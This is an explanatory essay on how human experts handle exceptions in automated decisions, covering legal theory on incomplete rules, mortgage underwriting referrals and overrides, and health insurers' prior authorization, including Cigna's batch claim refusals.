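# Human experts as exception handlers in automated decisions, and their role when models replace rules

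## What an exception is and who handles it

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies make the same kinds of decision thousands of times, such as whether to lend, whether to pay a claim, or whether a student qualifies for a grant. Many of them let software settle the routine cases and pass the rest to an expert, someone with professional knowledge of that kind of case, such as an underwriter, a clinician or an accountant. Businesses call this "management by exception". The consultancy Oliver Wyman describes the usual method, which is to write rules that connect the data to the decision, adjust them as results come in, and pick out the special cases for the people best placed to judge them. In one of its examples, a bank approves loans of up to about $50,000 immediately and sends only the exceptions to an officer.

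A rules engine, the simplest software for automating decisions, applies if-then conditions that people wrote in advance. A learned model scores or decides cases using patterns in past data. An instruction-following model is a language model that receives a policy in ordinary language and applies it to each case. A rules engine's failures are the easiest to see, but each system fails in different ways and so leaves the expert different work.

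### A small rules engine at work

Suppose a bank automates its small-business loans with four conditions, which the software tries in order:

1. If the firm has filed fewer than two years of accounts, decline.
2. If the owner missed a loan payment in the past twelve months, decline.
3. If profit in each of the last two years was at least twice the yearly repayment, approve.
4. If profit in each of the last two years was below the yearly repayment, decline.

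If none of the four holds, the software stops and sends the file to a loan officer.

Three firms apply, each for a loan that would cost $12,000 a year to repay. A bakery with six years of accounts made $31,000 and $35,000 in the last two, so the software approves it under condition 3. A courier firm that opened last spring fails condition 1. A boatyard with a long record and no missed payments made $40,000 in one year and $5,000 in the next, when a flood closed it for four months. Condition 3 requires two good years and condition 4 requires two bad ones, so no condition covers the boatyard. The software stops and passes the file to an expert. This handover is called a referral, and mortgage lenders' software works in much the same way when it refers an application to an underwriter.

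Suppose two grocers, each with ten years of healthy accounts, merged in January. The merged company has not yet filed any accounts, so the software instantly declines its loan application under condition 1. The bank wrote that condition to keep out firms without a record, but both grocers have one. Nobody at the bank will learn of the mistake unless the grocers complain or somebody reads through the declined files. If a loan officer finds it and approves the loan, the approval is an override, an expert's decision that replaces the one the software made or proposed.

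An exception is a case that the standard procedure cannot settle, or settles in a way that defeats the policy's purpose. The software produced no answer for the boatyard and a bad one for the grocers, so both are exceptions.

### Where exceptions come from

Some exceptions are situations that the rule writers did not foresee, such as a flood at a boatyard. In others, such as a merger of grocers, a rule gives an absurd result. Exceptions also arise when facts are missing or conflict. If one credit bureau reports a missed payment in March and the lender's own letter denies it, condition 2 cannot be checked reliably. Other exceptions arise when someone contests the outcome. The courier firm's owner may accept every fact in the file and still object that the bank should lend to new businesses.

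Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, give an early empirical account of how common exceptions are. They studied order processing at a large American electronics manufacturer through interviews, company records and eight working days of observation. The firm handled about 100,000 orders a year, each with some 250 pieces of information. Software worked out each product's configuration, assigned its components to factories and set a shipping date. The firm still employed a hundred order processors, and every order needed some manual work, although the designers had expected only limited help from people. About 92% of orders had no mistakes when they left the process. The other 8,000 a year went on to the factory or the customer with a mistake, and some customers received machines that did not work.

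The causes were much like the bank's. Orders arrived without an address or with the wrong components. The software still assigned work by its original rules, although the company had since opened and merged factories. Exceptions caused by conflicting goals were harder to eliminate. Salespeople had revenue targets, so they submitted half-finished orders and called to ask for priority. Official policy was first come, first served, but the order processors followed an unwritten list of important customers. Management tried to end such requests by building the official policy into the software, but this only made the exceptions more laborious to handle. Strong and Miller therefore advise companies to eliminate the exceptions caused by outdated software and to design properly for those caused by conflicting goals, since these will persist. Their study covers one firm in the early 1990s, and the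 percentages describe only that firm.

### Why no rulebook is complete

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that no author, however patient, could write rules that settle every case. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles and roller skates share only some of its features, so the wording does not settle whether the ban covers them. Hart called this property of rules their open texture. Further rules about how to interpret "vehicle" reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it, because they too consist of general words.

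Besides the limits of language, Hart argued, rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. The people who wrote the park rule chose quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children driving electric toy cars. The rule therefore contains no answer for toy cars. Whoever decides the case must choose one, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite. The boatyard is the same sort of case, since the bank never settled how much one disastrous year should count.

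The author of a rule can suppress such choices by fixing the meaning of each term beforehand. Hart objects that this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Every rules engine must fix meanings this way. Condition 1 turns "has a track record" into "has filed two years of accounts", and that precision works against the grocers.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, raised a further difficulty for an earlier version of Hart's argument. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as attacking the idea that words alone settle even the plain cases, and as claiming that one must always consult the rule's purpose. Even the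 weaker claim that some exceptions look exactly like routine cases is a problem for anyone who automates decisions, because software that matches only the words will miss those exceptions.

Economists reach a similar conclusion from studying contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why hardly anyone writes one. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 states no exceptions, though the parties surely did not mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop. Drafters fail to think of some circumstances, decide that working out others would take too much effort, or leave out facts that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and expect a third party with better information to fill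 it later.

Leaving some cases out of an automated system can therefore save money. At the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied, one system for assigning large products to factories went into service although it covered only 80% of orders. The rest were complicated and rare, and having people handle them cost less than writing and maintaining the rules would have. Management had asked for at least 95% coverage and disliked the lower figure.

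If gaps are unavoidable, somebody needs the authority to fill them. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) calls this the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. If a coal contract sets no limit on ash, the mine's owner decides how much ash the power plant gets. In the bank's process, the loan officer holds that right in the boatyard's case because the software stopped, but nobody exercised it in the grocers' case.

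### Four tasks for the expert

Talk of "a human in the loop" runs together several jobs that need different knowledge and different powers.

One job for people is to supply a missing fact. CloudFactory, a company that sells the labour of trained outside workers, reports an interview with James Taylor, who runs a decision-management firm. Taylor breaks a disability claim into small questions, such as whether a doctor's report states that the claimant has a broken leg. A person can answer that without a medical degree or authority over the claim. He recommends that people improve the software's inputs in this way and seldom override its decisions, because a sound override requires deep expertise and all the information in the case. CloudFactory has an interest in this advice because it sells such labour, but the distinction between supplying inputs and overriding decisions is a good one.

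To decide the boatyard's case, however, the loan officer has to judge whether the flood was a one-off and whether the bank should bear the risk. This requires discretion, the authority to decide a case on its merits where the rules leave room or give a bad result. It also requires knowledge that nobody has written down. Strong and Miller's experienced order processors processed one and a half times as many orders as the novices, who had to ask around.

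An expert who checks a proposed decision starts from the software's answer, which affects how they review the case. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on software that supports officials in legal decisions. They found that most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision, because the officials relied on it too heavily. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough is called automation bias. It weakens any human review, whether the expert examines the case before or after the decision takes effect.

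The last step is to change the policy. If flooded firms keep turning up, somebody should write a condition for them, or each officer will have to solve the same problem again. Strong and Miller found that this step easily fails. Order processors became so good at working around the software's mistakes that fixing it seemed less urgent, and the people who maintained it did not always hear about the problem. Strong and Miller also worried about training, because experts who see only the hardest cases never get the practice that easy cases used to give.

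### How discretion moved to the designers

Public administration has the best-documented history of who holds discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom in granting benefits or imposing penalties. He argued that their daily decisions and habits in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

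Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers took over decisions from officials in the Dutch student grants department. The officials once judged every applicant individually, and not always well. They gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anybody with a car could pay for his own education. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters, but each step it automated required standard inputs from the step before. By the early 1980s, officers mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Under a 1986 law, the computer decided alone, and a person considered the application only if the student lodged an objection.

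Officials also lost much of their discretion over speeding fines. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Then a new law fixed the penalty according to the speed, cameras took over most of the observing, and the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine for a missing sign.

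The prejudice about sewing and the allowance for the missing sign both disappeared. Discretion passed to the system designers, who had to turn the statute into decision trees and choose a definition for each vague term. Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the successors of Lipsky's officials. The designers' choices can be unlawful. A Dutch court, for example, rejected the way the student finance software calculated travel expenses. Because designers decide for everyone at once, their errors aren't limited to one applicant at a time, as a caseworker's are. They also decide before any applicant has appeared, which is when H. L. A. Hart thought rule-makers know least. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let citizens point out circumstances that the software ignores.

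They limit their claim to large agencies that process routine legal cases. It is easy to write software for a law with an if-then structure, but not for one that lists interests for an official to weigh. The literature review *Digital Discretion* also concludes that the scope of street-level work is shrinking, and suggests that this strengthens ethical and democratic values but weakens professional and relational ones.

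### When no rule fits

When no rule covers a case, a rules engine visibly stops. The manufacturer Strong and Miller describe used such a system to configure products. It handled 98% of orders correctly and, for the rest, reported what had prevented it from finishing. The software that assigned components to factories didn't flag its failures. It returned a factory for each component, often the wrong one, so the staff had to check every line of every order. Undetected exceptions take more work because somebody has to look for them among all the cases that went well.

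A learned model normally gives no sign that a case is an exception. It returns a score for the boatyard just as it does for the bakery, and nothing in its output corresponds to "none of the four holds". The organisation has to build a way to detect exceptions. Dean Abbott, a data scientist whom CloudFactory also interviewed, describes a San Diego company that bought truckers' unpaid invoices at a discount. Its model identified some invoices as very safe and others as very risky, and people handled the "squishy middle", where the estimated chance of success was between 30% and 70%. A band like this catches cases with uncertain predictions but misses those the model scores wrongly with high confidence, perhaps because the past data held nothing similar. The designer also chooses the band's limits, and those limits determine which applicants reach a person.

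With an instruction-following model, nobody needs to translate the policy into decision trees, which was the obstacle that limited the Dutch agencies. The policy is still incomplete. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument about contracts to language models, on the grounds that real applications are too complex for anyone to specify the right action in every situation. But the software can now decide cases that the policy doesn't settle. If the bank's policy is to lend to established firms that can repay, the model can read the boatyard owner's letter about the flood, discount the bad year and approve the loan. It may instead apply the policy more literally than a loan officer would and refuse. Either way, the process runs to its end, and a person sees the file only if the bank has arranged a review or the model escalates the case, meaning that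 it chooses to refer it to a person.

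## Mortgage applications: rules refer hard cases to an underwriter

American mortgage lenders use a process like the one described above for small-business loans, but on a far larger scale, and the rules their experts must follow are public. Two organisations write the rules discussed here, though neither lends to the public. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses when borrowers default. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders and publishes the conditions that a loan must meet. A lender can choose not to follow either set of rules, but then it cannot get FHA insurance or sell the loan to Fannie Mae.

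### What the software returns

The lender first enters the borrower's income, debts, savings and credit report into an automated underwriting system. For an FHA loan, that system sends the data to a scorecard called TOTAL, which HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* describes as a "statistically derived algorithm". TOTAL is therefore a learned model with written rules around it. Ordinary FHA loans must go through it. The exceptions are assumptions, in which a buyer takes over the seller's mortgage, and streamline refinances, which replace one FHA loan with another through a simpler process.

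TOTAL returns either "accept" or "refer" and has no "decline" result. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual review, unless the file meets one of the conditions for a downgrade. "Refer" means that a Direct Endorsement underwriter, a lender's expert who can approve loans for FHA insurance, must assess the application. HUD also forbids lenders to accept or deny a loan solely on TOTAL's assessment. Under a rule like that, the two merged grocers would have reached a loan officer.

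Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter (DU), can pass FHA applications to TOTAL. If the lender plans to sell the loan to Fannie Mae instead, DU assesses the risk itself and returns one of four results. "Approve/Eligible" clears the loan for sale. "Out of Scope" means that DU cannot assess that type of loan. "Approve/Ineligible" means that the risk is acceptable but the loan fails to meet some other condition of sale. In that case, Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06* (2015) requires the lender to work out whether the unmet condition adds a risk that DU did not account for.

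The fourth result, "Refer with Caution", is harsher than the FHA's "Refer". If the data were accurate, the lender cannot deliver the loan as a DU loan, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2019). Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* allows manual underwriting if serious errors in the credit report produced the result, or if extenuating circumstances explain the borrower's bad credit. But the lender then loses some legal protection. A lender that sells a loan guarantees that the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules. Fannie Mae waives part of that guarantee for qualifying DU loans, but not for loans that an underwriter approved manually after a "Refer with Caution". An underwriter who disagrees with DU therefore exposes the employer to more risk than one who agrees.

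National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reports that Fannie Mae has also removed a fixed condition from DU, the minimum credit score. DU now determines whether a loan is eligible through a wider analysis that includes factors such as rental payments.

### When an underwriter must set an approval aside

Since TOTAL cannot flag its own exceptions, HUD wrote a list of warning signs for people to look for. If any of them is present, HUD's *II.A.4.a. Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015) requires the lender to downgrade an "Accept" and underwrite the loan by hand, as though TOTAL had referred it. The signs include a bankruptcy that ended less than two years ago and $1,000 or more in debts that the borrower disputes and has stopped paying as agreed. Another is a fall of more than 20% in the income of the borrower's business, so the owner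 of the flooded boatyard would reach an underwriter even if TOTAL had accepted the application.

The broadest item covers information that nobody could enter into TOTAL or that TOTAL could not evaluate. UHM's *FHA Manual Underwriting Job Aid*, a lender's guide for its own staff, lists it among the common reasons for underwriting a loan by hand. Unlike a bankruptcy date, this item has no fixed test, so it is applied only if somebody reads the documents and realises that the software has missed something.

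Fannie Mae has similar rules for DU. If the printed credit report contains negative information that DU did not pick up, the lender must act whenever that information would have changed the recommendation. If DU approves a loan after leaving out a debt that the borrower disputes, and the debt turns out to be the borrower's and correctly recorded, Fannie Mae no longer accepts the loan as a DU loan. The lender may then underwrite it manually if that type of loan qualifies. In such a case, a person first has to check whose debt it is and whether the record is correct, before anyone has to judge the risk.

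### A referred file in numbers

Suppose a warehouse supervisor earns $6,000 a month before tax and wants an FHA loan for a one-family house. The mortgage payment, including property tax and insurance, would be $2,160. She also pays $340 a month on a car loan, $200 on a student loan and $60 on a credit card. The mortgage payment would take 36% of her income ($2,160 ÷ $6,000), and all her debt payments together would take 46% ($2,760 ÷ $6,000), which lenders call her debt-to-income ratio. She has a credit score of 610 and a short credit history, and TOTAL returns "Refer".

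The underwriter now has to apply the limits in HUD's *II.A.5.d. Final Underwriting Decision (Manual)* (2016), which are higher for borrowers with "compensating factors", documented strengths that make a heavier debt less risky. The limits for a borrower with a score of at least 580 are as follows, with dollar amounts calculated from the supervisor's income.

| Housing / total debt limit | What the borrower needs | Most she may pay for housing | Most she may pay in total |
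|---|---|---|---|
| 31% / 43% | Nothing further | $1,860 | $2,580 |
| 37% / 47% | One compensating factor | $2,220 | $2,820 |
| 40% / 40% | No discretionary debt | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 40% / 50% | Two compensating factors | $2,400 | $3,000 |

HUD often revises its handbook, but lenders still use these ratios. TENA's *FHA Updates Single Family Housing Policy Handbook* (2025) describes the most recent policy changes as minor. Lower's *FHA Loan DTI Requirements*, a lender's page for borrowers, gives the same 31/43 and 37/47 tiers.

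The supervisor exceeds both limits in the first row, but she will have $7,900 in savings left after the purchase. HUD counts savings as a compensating factor for a one-family house if they cover at least three monthly mortgage payments, or $6,480 for her. A bank statement showing her savings therefore puts her in the second row, and the underwriter may approve the loan. The underwriter must still be satisfied with how she has repaid past debts because, according to UHM's guide, compensating factors cannot make up for a bad credit history.

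Suppose the underwriter then finds a furniture loan of $150 a month that she left off the application. Her monthly debts rise to $2,910, or 48.5% of her income, so she needs a second factor. HUD accepts a small rise in housing costs as a factor only if the rise is no more than $100 or 5% of the current payment, whichever is less. She pays $1,950 in rent, so her limit is $97.50, but the mortgage would raise her payment by $210. Unless she has another factor, such as enough income left after regular expenses, the underwriter must refuse the loan, even if she seems reliable.

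If the lender wants to sell the supervisor's loan to Fannie Mae, an underwriter has less flexibility than the software, although people often expect the reverse. Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) sets the usual maximum for a manually underwritten loan at 36% of income, or 45% for borrowers with high enough credit scores and savings. DU can approve up to 50%. With her original debts at 46%, the supervisor could get a loan if DU approved her, but an underwriter could not approve her manually. One likely reason for the difference is that DU weighs every risk factor the same way each time, whereas manual underwriting relies on the judgement of people Fannie Mae does not employ.

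### How HUD narrowed the underwriter's discretion

Underwriters used to have more freedom, because an earlier HUD handbook described compensating factors as guidelines. A borrower could qualify by showing an ability to save and "a conservative attitude toward using credit", or by making a down payment of 10% or more. The FHA announced "more definitive" standards for manual underwriting in a Federal Register (2013) notice. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2014-02* (2014) then set maximum ratios by credit score and compensating factor.

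HUD moved discretion from underwriters to the people who wrote a handbook, but still had a person apply the rules, whereas the Dutch student grants department moved its officials' discretion to software designers. The stricter rules leave less room for an underwriter's prejudices than a phrase like "conservative attitude" does, but they also produce bad results for applicants near the cutoff. If the supervisor had $6,400 in savings instead of $7,900, she would miss the requirement by $80.

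Lenders further limit the underwriter's discretion with their own rules, called overlays. HUD's manual rules allow for a borrower who has no credit score, but FCM TPO's *FHA Overlays* (2026) requires at least one score from every borrower, so an applicant without one never gets the individual assessment that HUD permits. Carrington Mortgage Services' *CMS Third Party Originator FHA Loan Guideline Updates* (2025) applies the manual standards to applicants with scores of 640 or less even when the software returns "Accept". *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans* (Brooks, 2019) reports that the FHA also ordered lenders to manually underwrite applicants who combined low scores with high debt ratios.

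A lender may be stricter than Fannie Mae, but it has to treat similar loans alike. For example, it could assume a higher minimum credit card payment than Fannie Mae does, as long as it does so for every borrower with card debt. An underwriter with doubts about one applicant cannot apply a stricter test to that person alone.

The underwriter still has to decide whether overtime pay will continue, or whether a letter explaining two late payments is believable. HUD holds the Direct Endorsement underwriter ultimately responsible for the decision, and the file must contain evidence for each conclusion. The underwriter can't rely on a private impression that the applicant is careful with money unless it is documented in a form that HUD recognises.

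### Overrides above and below a cut-off

When TOTAL refers a file, the underwriter makes a decision that the software left open. At many other lenders, a credit-score cut-off decides the case, and an officer who disagrees has to override it. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of override. In a low-side override, the lender treats the applicant more favourably than the algorithm did, typically by approving someone below the cut-off. In a high-side override, the lender refuses someone who passed, or offers them worse terms.

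Bank supervisors accept overrides but expect banks to track them. In a 1997 bulletin, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, told bank managers to review reports on how their scoring models perform, "including the performance of overrides". Its examiners had found problems such as inconsistent use of scoring models, "including excessive overrides" (OCC, 1997). The Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-5.8.39* requires banks to name the staff who approve overrides, identify each override and track the performance of overrides separately.

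The acceptable rate of overrides is less clear. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, repeats a rumour that OCC examiners look for discrimination once overrides pass 10%, but adds that the figure is not in their written procedures. The concern is reasonable, because if officers tend to make exceptions for applicants who resemble themselves, the discrimination will show up first in the overrides.

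The performance of overrides is hard to track. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 620 or more, and in one year its officers also approve 200 people below that line. Two years later 18 of the 200, or 9%, have defaulted, compared with 6% of borrowers just above the line. If the model had predicted that 14% of the 200 would default, the officers chose much better than the score alone would have, despite the higher default rate. Whether the loans were worth making then depends on whether the lender earns enough to cover a 9% default rate. High-side overrides, in which an officer refuses someone above the line, are even harder to track because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. An officer can turn away good borrowers for years without it showing in the lender's figures.

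### Evidence on whether discretion improves decisions

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, avoided part of this problem with a randomised experiment. They worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores to a large group of lenders, who use them every month to decide how much credit to give. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider on the company's platform to adjust the scores using their own judgement. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that lenders with the slider departed from the credit lines that the model recommended, and that this was followed by larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. The lenders seem to have used information that the model lacked.

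Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, reached the opposite conclusion about hiring managers. They studied 15 firms that used a job test to hire low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who went against the test more often made worse hires on average.

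Criteria Corp's *Can Pre-Employment Tests Predict Employee Success Better than a Human?* reports the size of some of these differences, though the company sells such tests and so has an interest in the result. By its account, workers with yellow scores stayed 17 days longer than those with red scores, an 18% gain in jobs where the median worker left after 99 days. Some managers followed the test exactly, while others regularly picked yellow or red applicants when green ones were available. The more often managers overrode the test in this way, the less the firm gained from testing.

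Costello and colleagues randomly assigned the power to adjust, so they can compare lenders who had it with similar lenders who did not. Hoffman and colleagues could not control how often managers departed from the test, so they had to infer the effect from existing differences between managers. Managers who departed from it often may also have differed in other ways. Comparing similar applicant pools reduces this problem but does not remove it.

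The experts' situations also differed. The lenders with the slider made decisions about business customers month after month and could know things about them that were not in any credit file. They could also adjust a score slightly without rejecting it. A manager who hires a call-centre worker after a short interview has less information and may simply prefer a likeable candidate to a reliable one. If the worker leaves after two months, the firm bears the cost rather than the manager.

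Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found both effects at an online lender to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing a model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used soft information (facts that do not fit into a database, such as the reason for a sudden dip in a firm's cash flow). They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. This fits the difference between the slider and the hiring test well, although the study covers only one lender.

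*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, casts more doubt on the practice of referring hard cases to people. It found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. If the same were true of mortgages, "Refer" would send underwriters the applications on which they do worst.

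That conclusion is uncertain because the experiment set people against an algorithm, whereas a mortgage underwriter starts with the algorithm's result and works under tight limits. An algorithm may well be better than a person at weighing bad figures, but the downgrade rules mostly concern misleading figures, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, and a person can find out what happened in those cases. The gap between people and the algorithm was also widest near cut-offs where underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. HUD's fixed limits and documentation rules make it harder for an underwriter to act on such a conflict.

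How the expert uses the recommendation matters too. Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, ran a field experiment that encouraged some loan officers to question a model's advice instead of simply accepting it. Those officers made more accurate and fairer decisions, according to his university's account, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026). The downgrade list in mortgage rules already does something similar by giving underwriters specific reasons to doubt an approval.

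### Language models and the underwriting rules

Fannie Mae now offers lenders Ask Poli, which it describes as an "AI-powered search tool" for questions about its *Selling Guide*. The tool helps an underwriter find a rule, such as how to count a lease payment, but DU or the underwriter still evaluates the application. This is a modest use of AI but a sensible place to start, because the guide's debt-to-income topic alone refers to more than a dozen others.

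An instruction-following model could in principle do much more of the work on the supervisor's file than a rules engine. Once the facts are settled, a rules engine could check the limits in the table, which takes only arithmetic. Reading bank statements, noticing the missing furniture loan and judging a borrower's explanation take longer, and much of that work involves ordinary language. HUD's rules would still require a Direct Endorsement underwriter to underwrite the loan after a "Refer", whatever software had prepared the file. The underwriter would then be checking a finished analysis instead of building one, which increases the risk of automation bias.

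## Health insurance: software approves, a clinician refuses

Many American health insurers divide decisions about treatment requests the way the FHA's scorecard does. Software can approve a request, but it passes anything it cannot approve to a person. The requests are part of prior authorization, which requires a doctor or hospital to get the insurer's approval before providing certain services, such as surgery, scans or some drugs. Insurers use the process to avoid paying for care that patients do not need, but it creates paperwork for doctors and can delay treatment.

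MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) describes where software is used in prior authorization. MACPAC is a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. States either run Medicaid themselves or pay private insurers, called managed care plans, to run it. The commission reviewed the research and the law, and interviewed states, plans, software vendors, and representatives of doctors and patients.

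### From request to refusal

Suppose a doctor wants an MRI of a patient's knee, and the insurer covers it only after six weeks of physical therapy. The doctor's office first checks whether the MRI needs approval, since each insurer has its own list of services that do. It then sends the insurer the diagnosis and the patient's records.

The insurer's software checks the request against clinical criteria, the written conditions under which the insurer considers a treatment medically necessary. If the records show six weeks of therapy, the software can approve the scan without anyone at the insurer reading the request. Otherwise it refers the request to a clinician with suitable expertise, such as a pharmacist for a drug. The clinician can approve the scan, ask for more documents, or make an adverse determination, which means refusing the service or approving less than the doctor asked for.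 The patient can appeal an adverse determination.

Insurers also refuse requests for non-medical reasons, such as an incomplete form. One state told MACPAC that its system issues these administrative refusals automatically, with instructions for the doctor's office to resubmit.

All the states and managed care plans that MACPAC interviewed use some automation, most often a rules engine that applies clinical criteria. They use automation most for scans, medical equipment, dental care and drugs, and much of the technology is old. Newer AI tools mainly prepare case files by turning faxes into searchable documents, pulling facts out of clinical notes and summarising reviewers' notes for appeals. One state has a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about a coverage manual, much like Fannie Mae's Ask Poli.

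Only some of the interviewees let software make decisions, and all of those said that it either approves a request or refers it to a clinician, and never refuses one on medical grounds. MACPAC had to rely on their accounts. States know little about how their plans use automation, and some would notice it only if refusal rates changed sharply. A patient advocate described a state algorithm with a coding error that led to refusals for large numbers of people. Either that software was refusing requests itself, or the people who checked its output missed the error.

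### The case for automating approvals

Insurers have a good argument for automating approvals, because a clinician who read every request would spend most of their time approving what other doctors had asked for. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023. These are private plans for people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over.

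Software approves requests far faster. MACPAC cites vendors' reports of a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, is working with a national insurer to process radiology requests without human involvement on either side. Answers come back within an hour, and the company claims a 92% success rate, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. A federal rule cuts the time Medicaid plans have to decide from 14 days to 7, and one plan told MACPAC that insurers may struggle to meet such deadlines without more automation.

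An insurer can also stop requiring approval. Cigna (2026) says it has reduced its medical prior authorizations by about 15% and supports faster electronic approvals for the rest. If an insurer approves nearly every request for a service, dropping the requirement saves more work than automating the approvals.

Critics of insurers' AI accept much of this argument. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) favour automatic approval for requests that clearly meet the rules, because it would reduce delays and leave clinicians more time for complex cases. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for a scan it could have refused, but a wrongful refusal may leave a patient without care. It therefore makes sense to let software approve requests on its own and require a clinician for refusals, provided the clinician actually reviews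 them.

Doctors' offices are automating their side as well. In one case study that MACPAC cites, drafting a request letter for orthopaedic surgery took ten minutes with a language model, down from one to two hours. Similar tools draft appeals. Patents filed by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer by revenue, describe software that could write requests, decide them, appeal the refusals and review the appeals. Health Care Uncovered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports these filings but notes that a patent does not prove anyone uses the technology.

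### How routing shapes the outcome

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. Stacie Sutter, a vice president at Ensemble, told TechTarget that these statements are technically true but incomplete, because "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her company works for hospitals and doctors, who are insurers' opponents in these disputes, but a simple calculation supports her point.

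Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for knee scans, and 900 of the patients have completed the required six weeks of therapy. For 700 of them, the therapy appears in billing codes that the software can read, but for the other 200 it appears only in a scanned letter. The software approves the 700 and sends a clinician the 200 with letters and the 100 that don't meet the rule. If the clinician is in a hurry and overlooks one letter in ten, they will refuse 20 scans that insurance should cover.

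All 20 had their therapy recorded in a letter rather than in billing codes. Patients with billing codes had the same medical histories but faced no risk of a wrongful refusal. The format of the records therefore determined who could be wrongly refused, even though the software refused nobody and a clinician signed every refusal.

The insurer can change the number of wrongful refusals without giving the clinician new instructions. If it tightens the software so that only 500 requests pass automatically, 400 eligible patients go to the clinician instead of 200. At the same error rate, wrongful refusals double to 40. The clinician would also have more files to read, which might raise the error rate.

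Software also affects the clinician's decision when it prepares the file. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI-written summary gives reviewers an idea of the "right" answer before they look at the evidence. If the summary of a knee request states that the patient has had no therapy, the clinician has little reason to search the attachments for a letter showing otherwise. Mello and colleagues would require insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary and recommendation of denial. They accept that this would save less time.

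For the 200 requests with letters, the software lacks only a fact that it could not read from the letter. A clerk or a language model could supply it, and the software could then approve the scan. Clinical judgement matters when the patient has not had the therapy but has a reason to skip it, such as a knee too badly injured for exercise.

### Cigna's batch refusals

Cigna's PxDx system shows how little review a clinician's signature can involve. Cigna applies PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to bills for treatment patients have already received, so it is not a form of prior authorization. The system is a rules engine that compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna pays if the pair is on its list and otherwise sends the claim to one of its medical directors, who are doctors employed to review claims.

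ProPublica, which investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken her about five years of full-time work. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

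The savings depended on this speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at the claim. It was cheaper to pay small bills without checking them. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A proper review of each refusal would probably have cost more than it saved.

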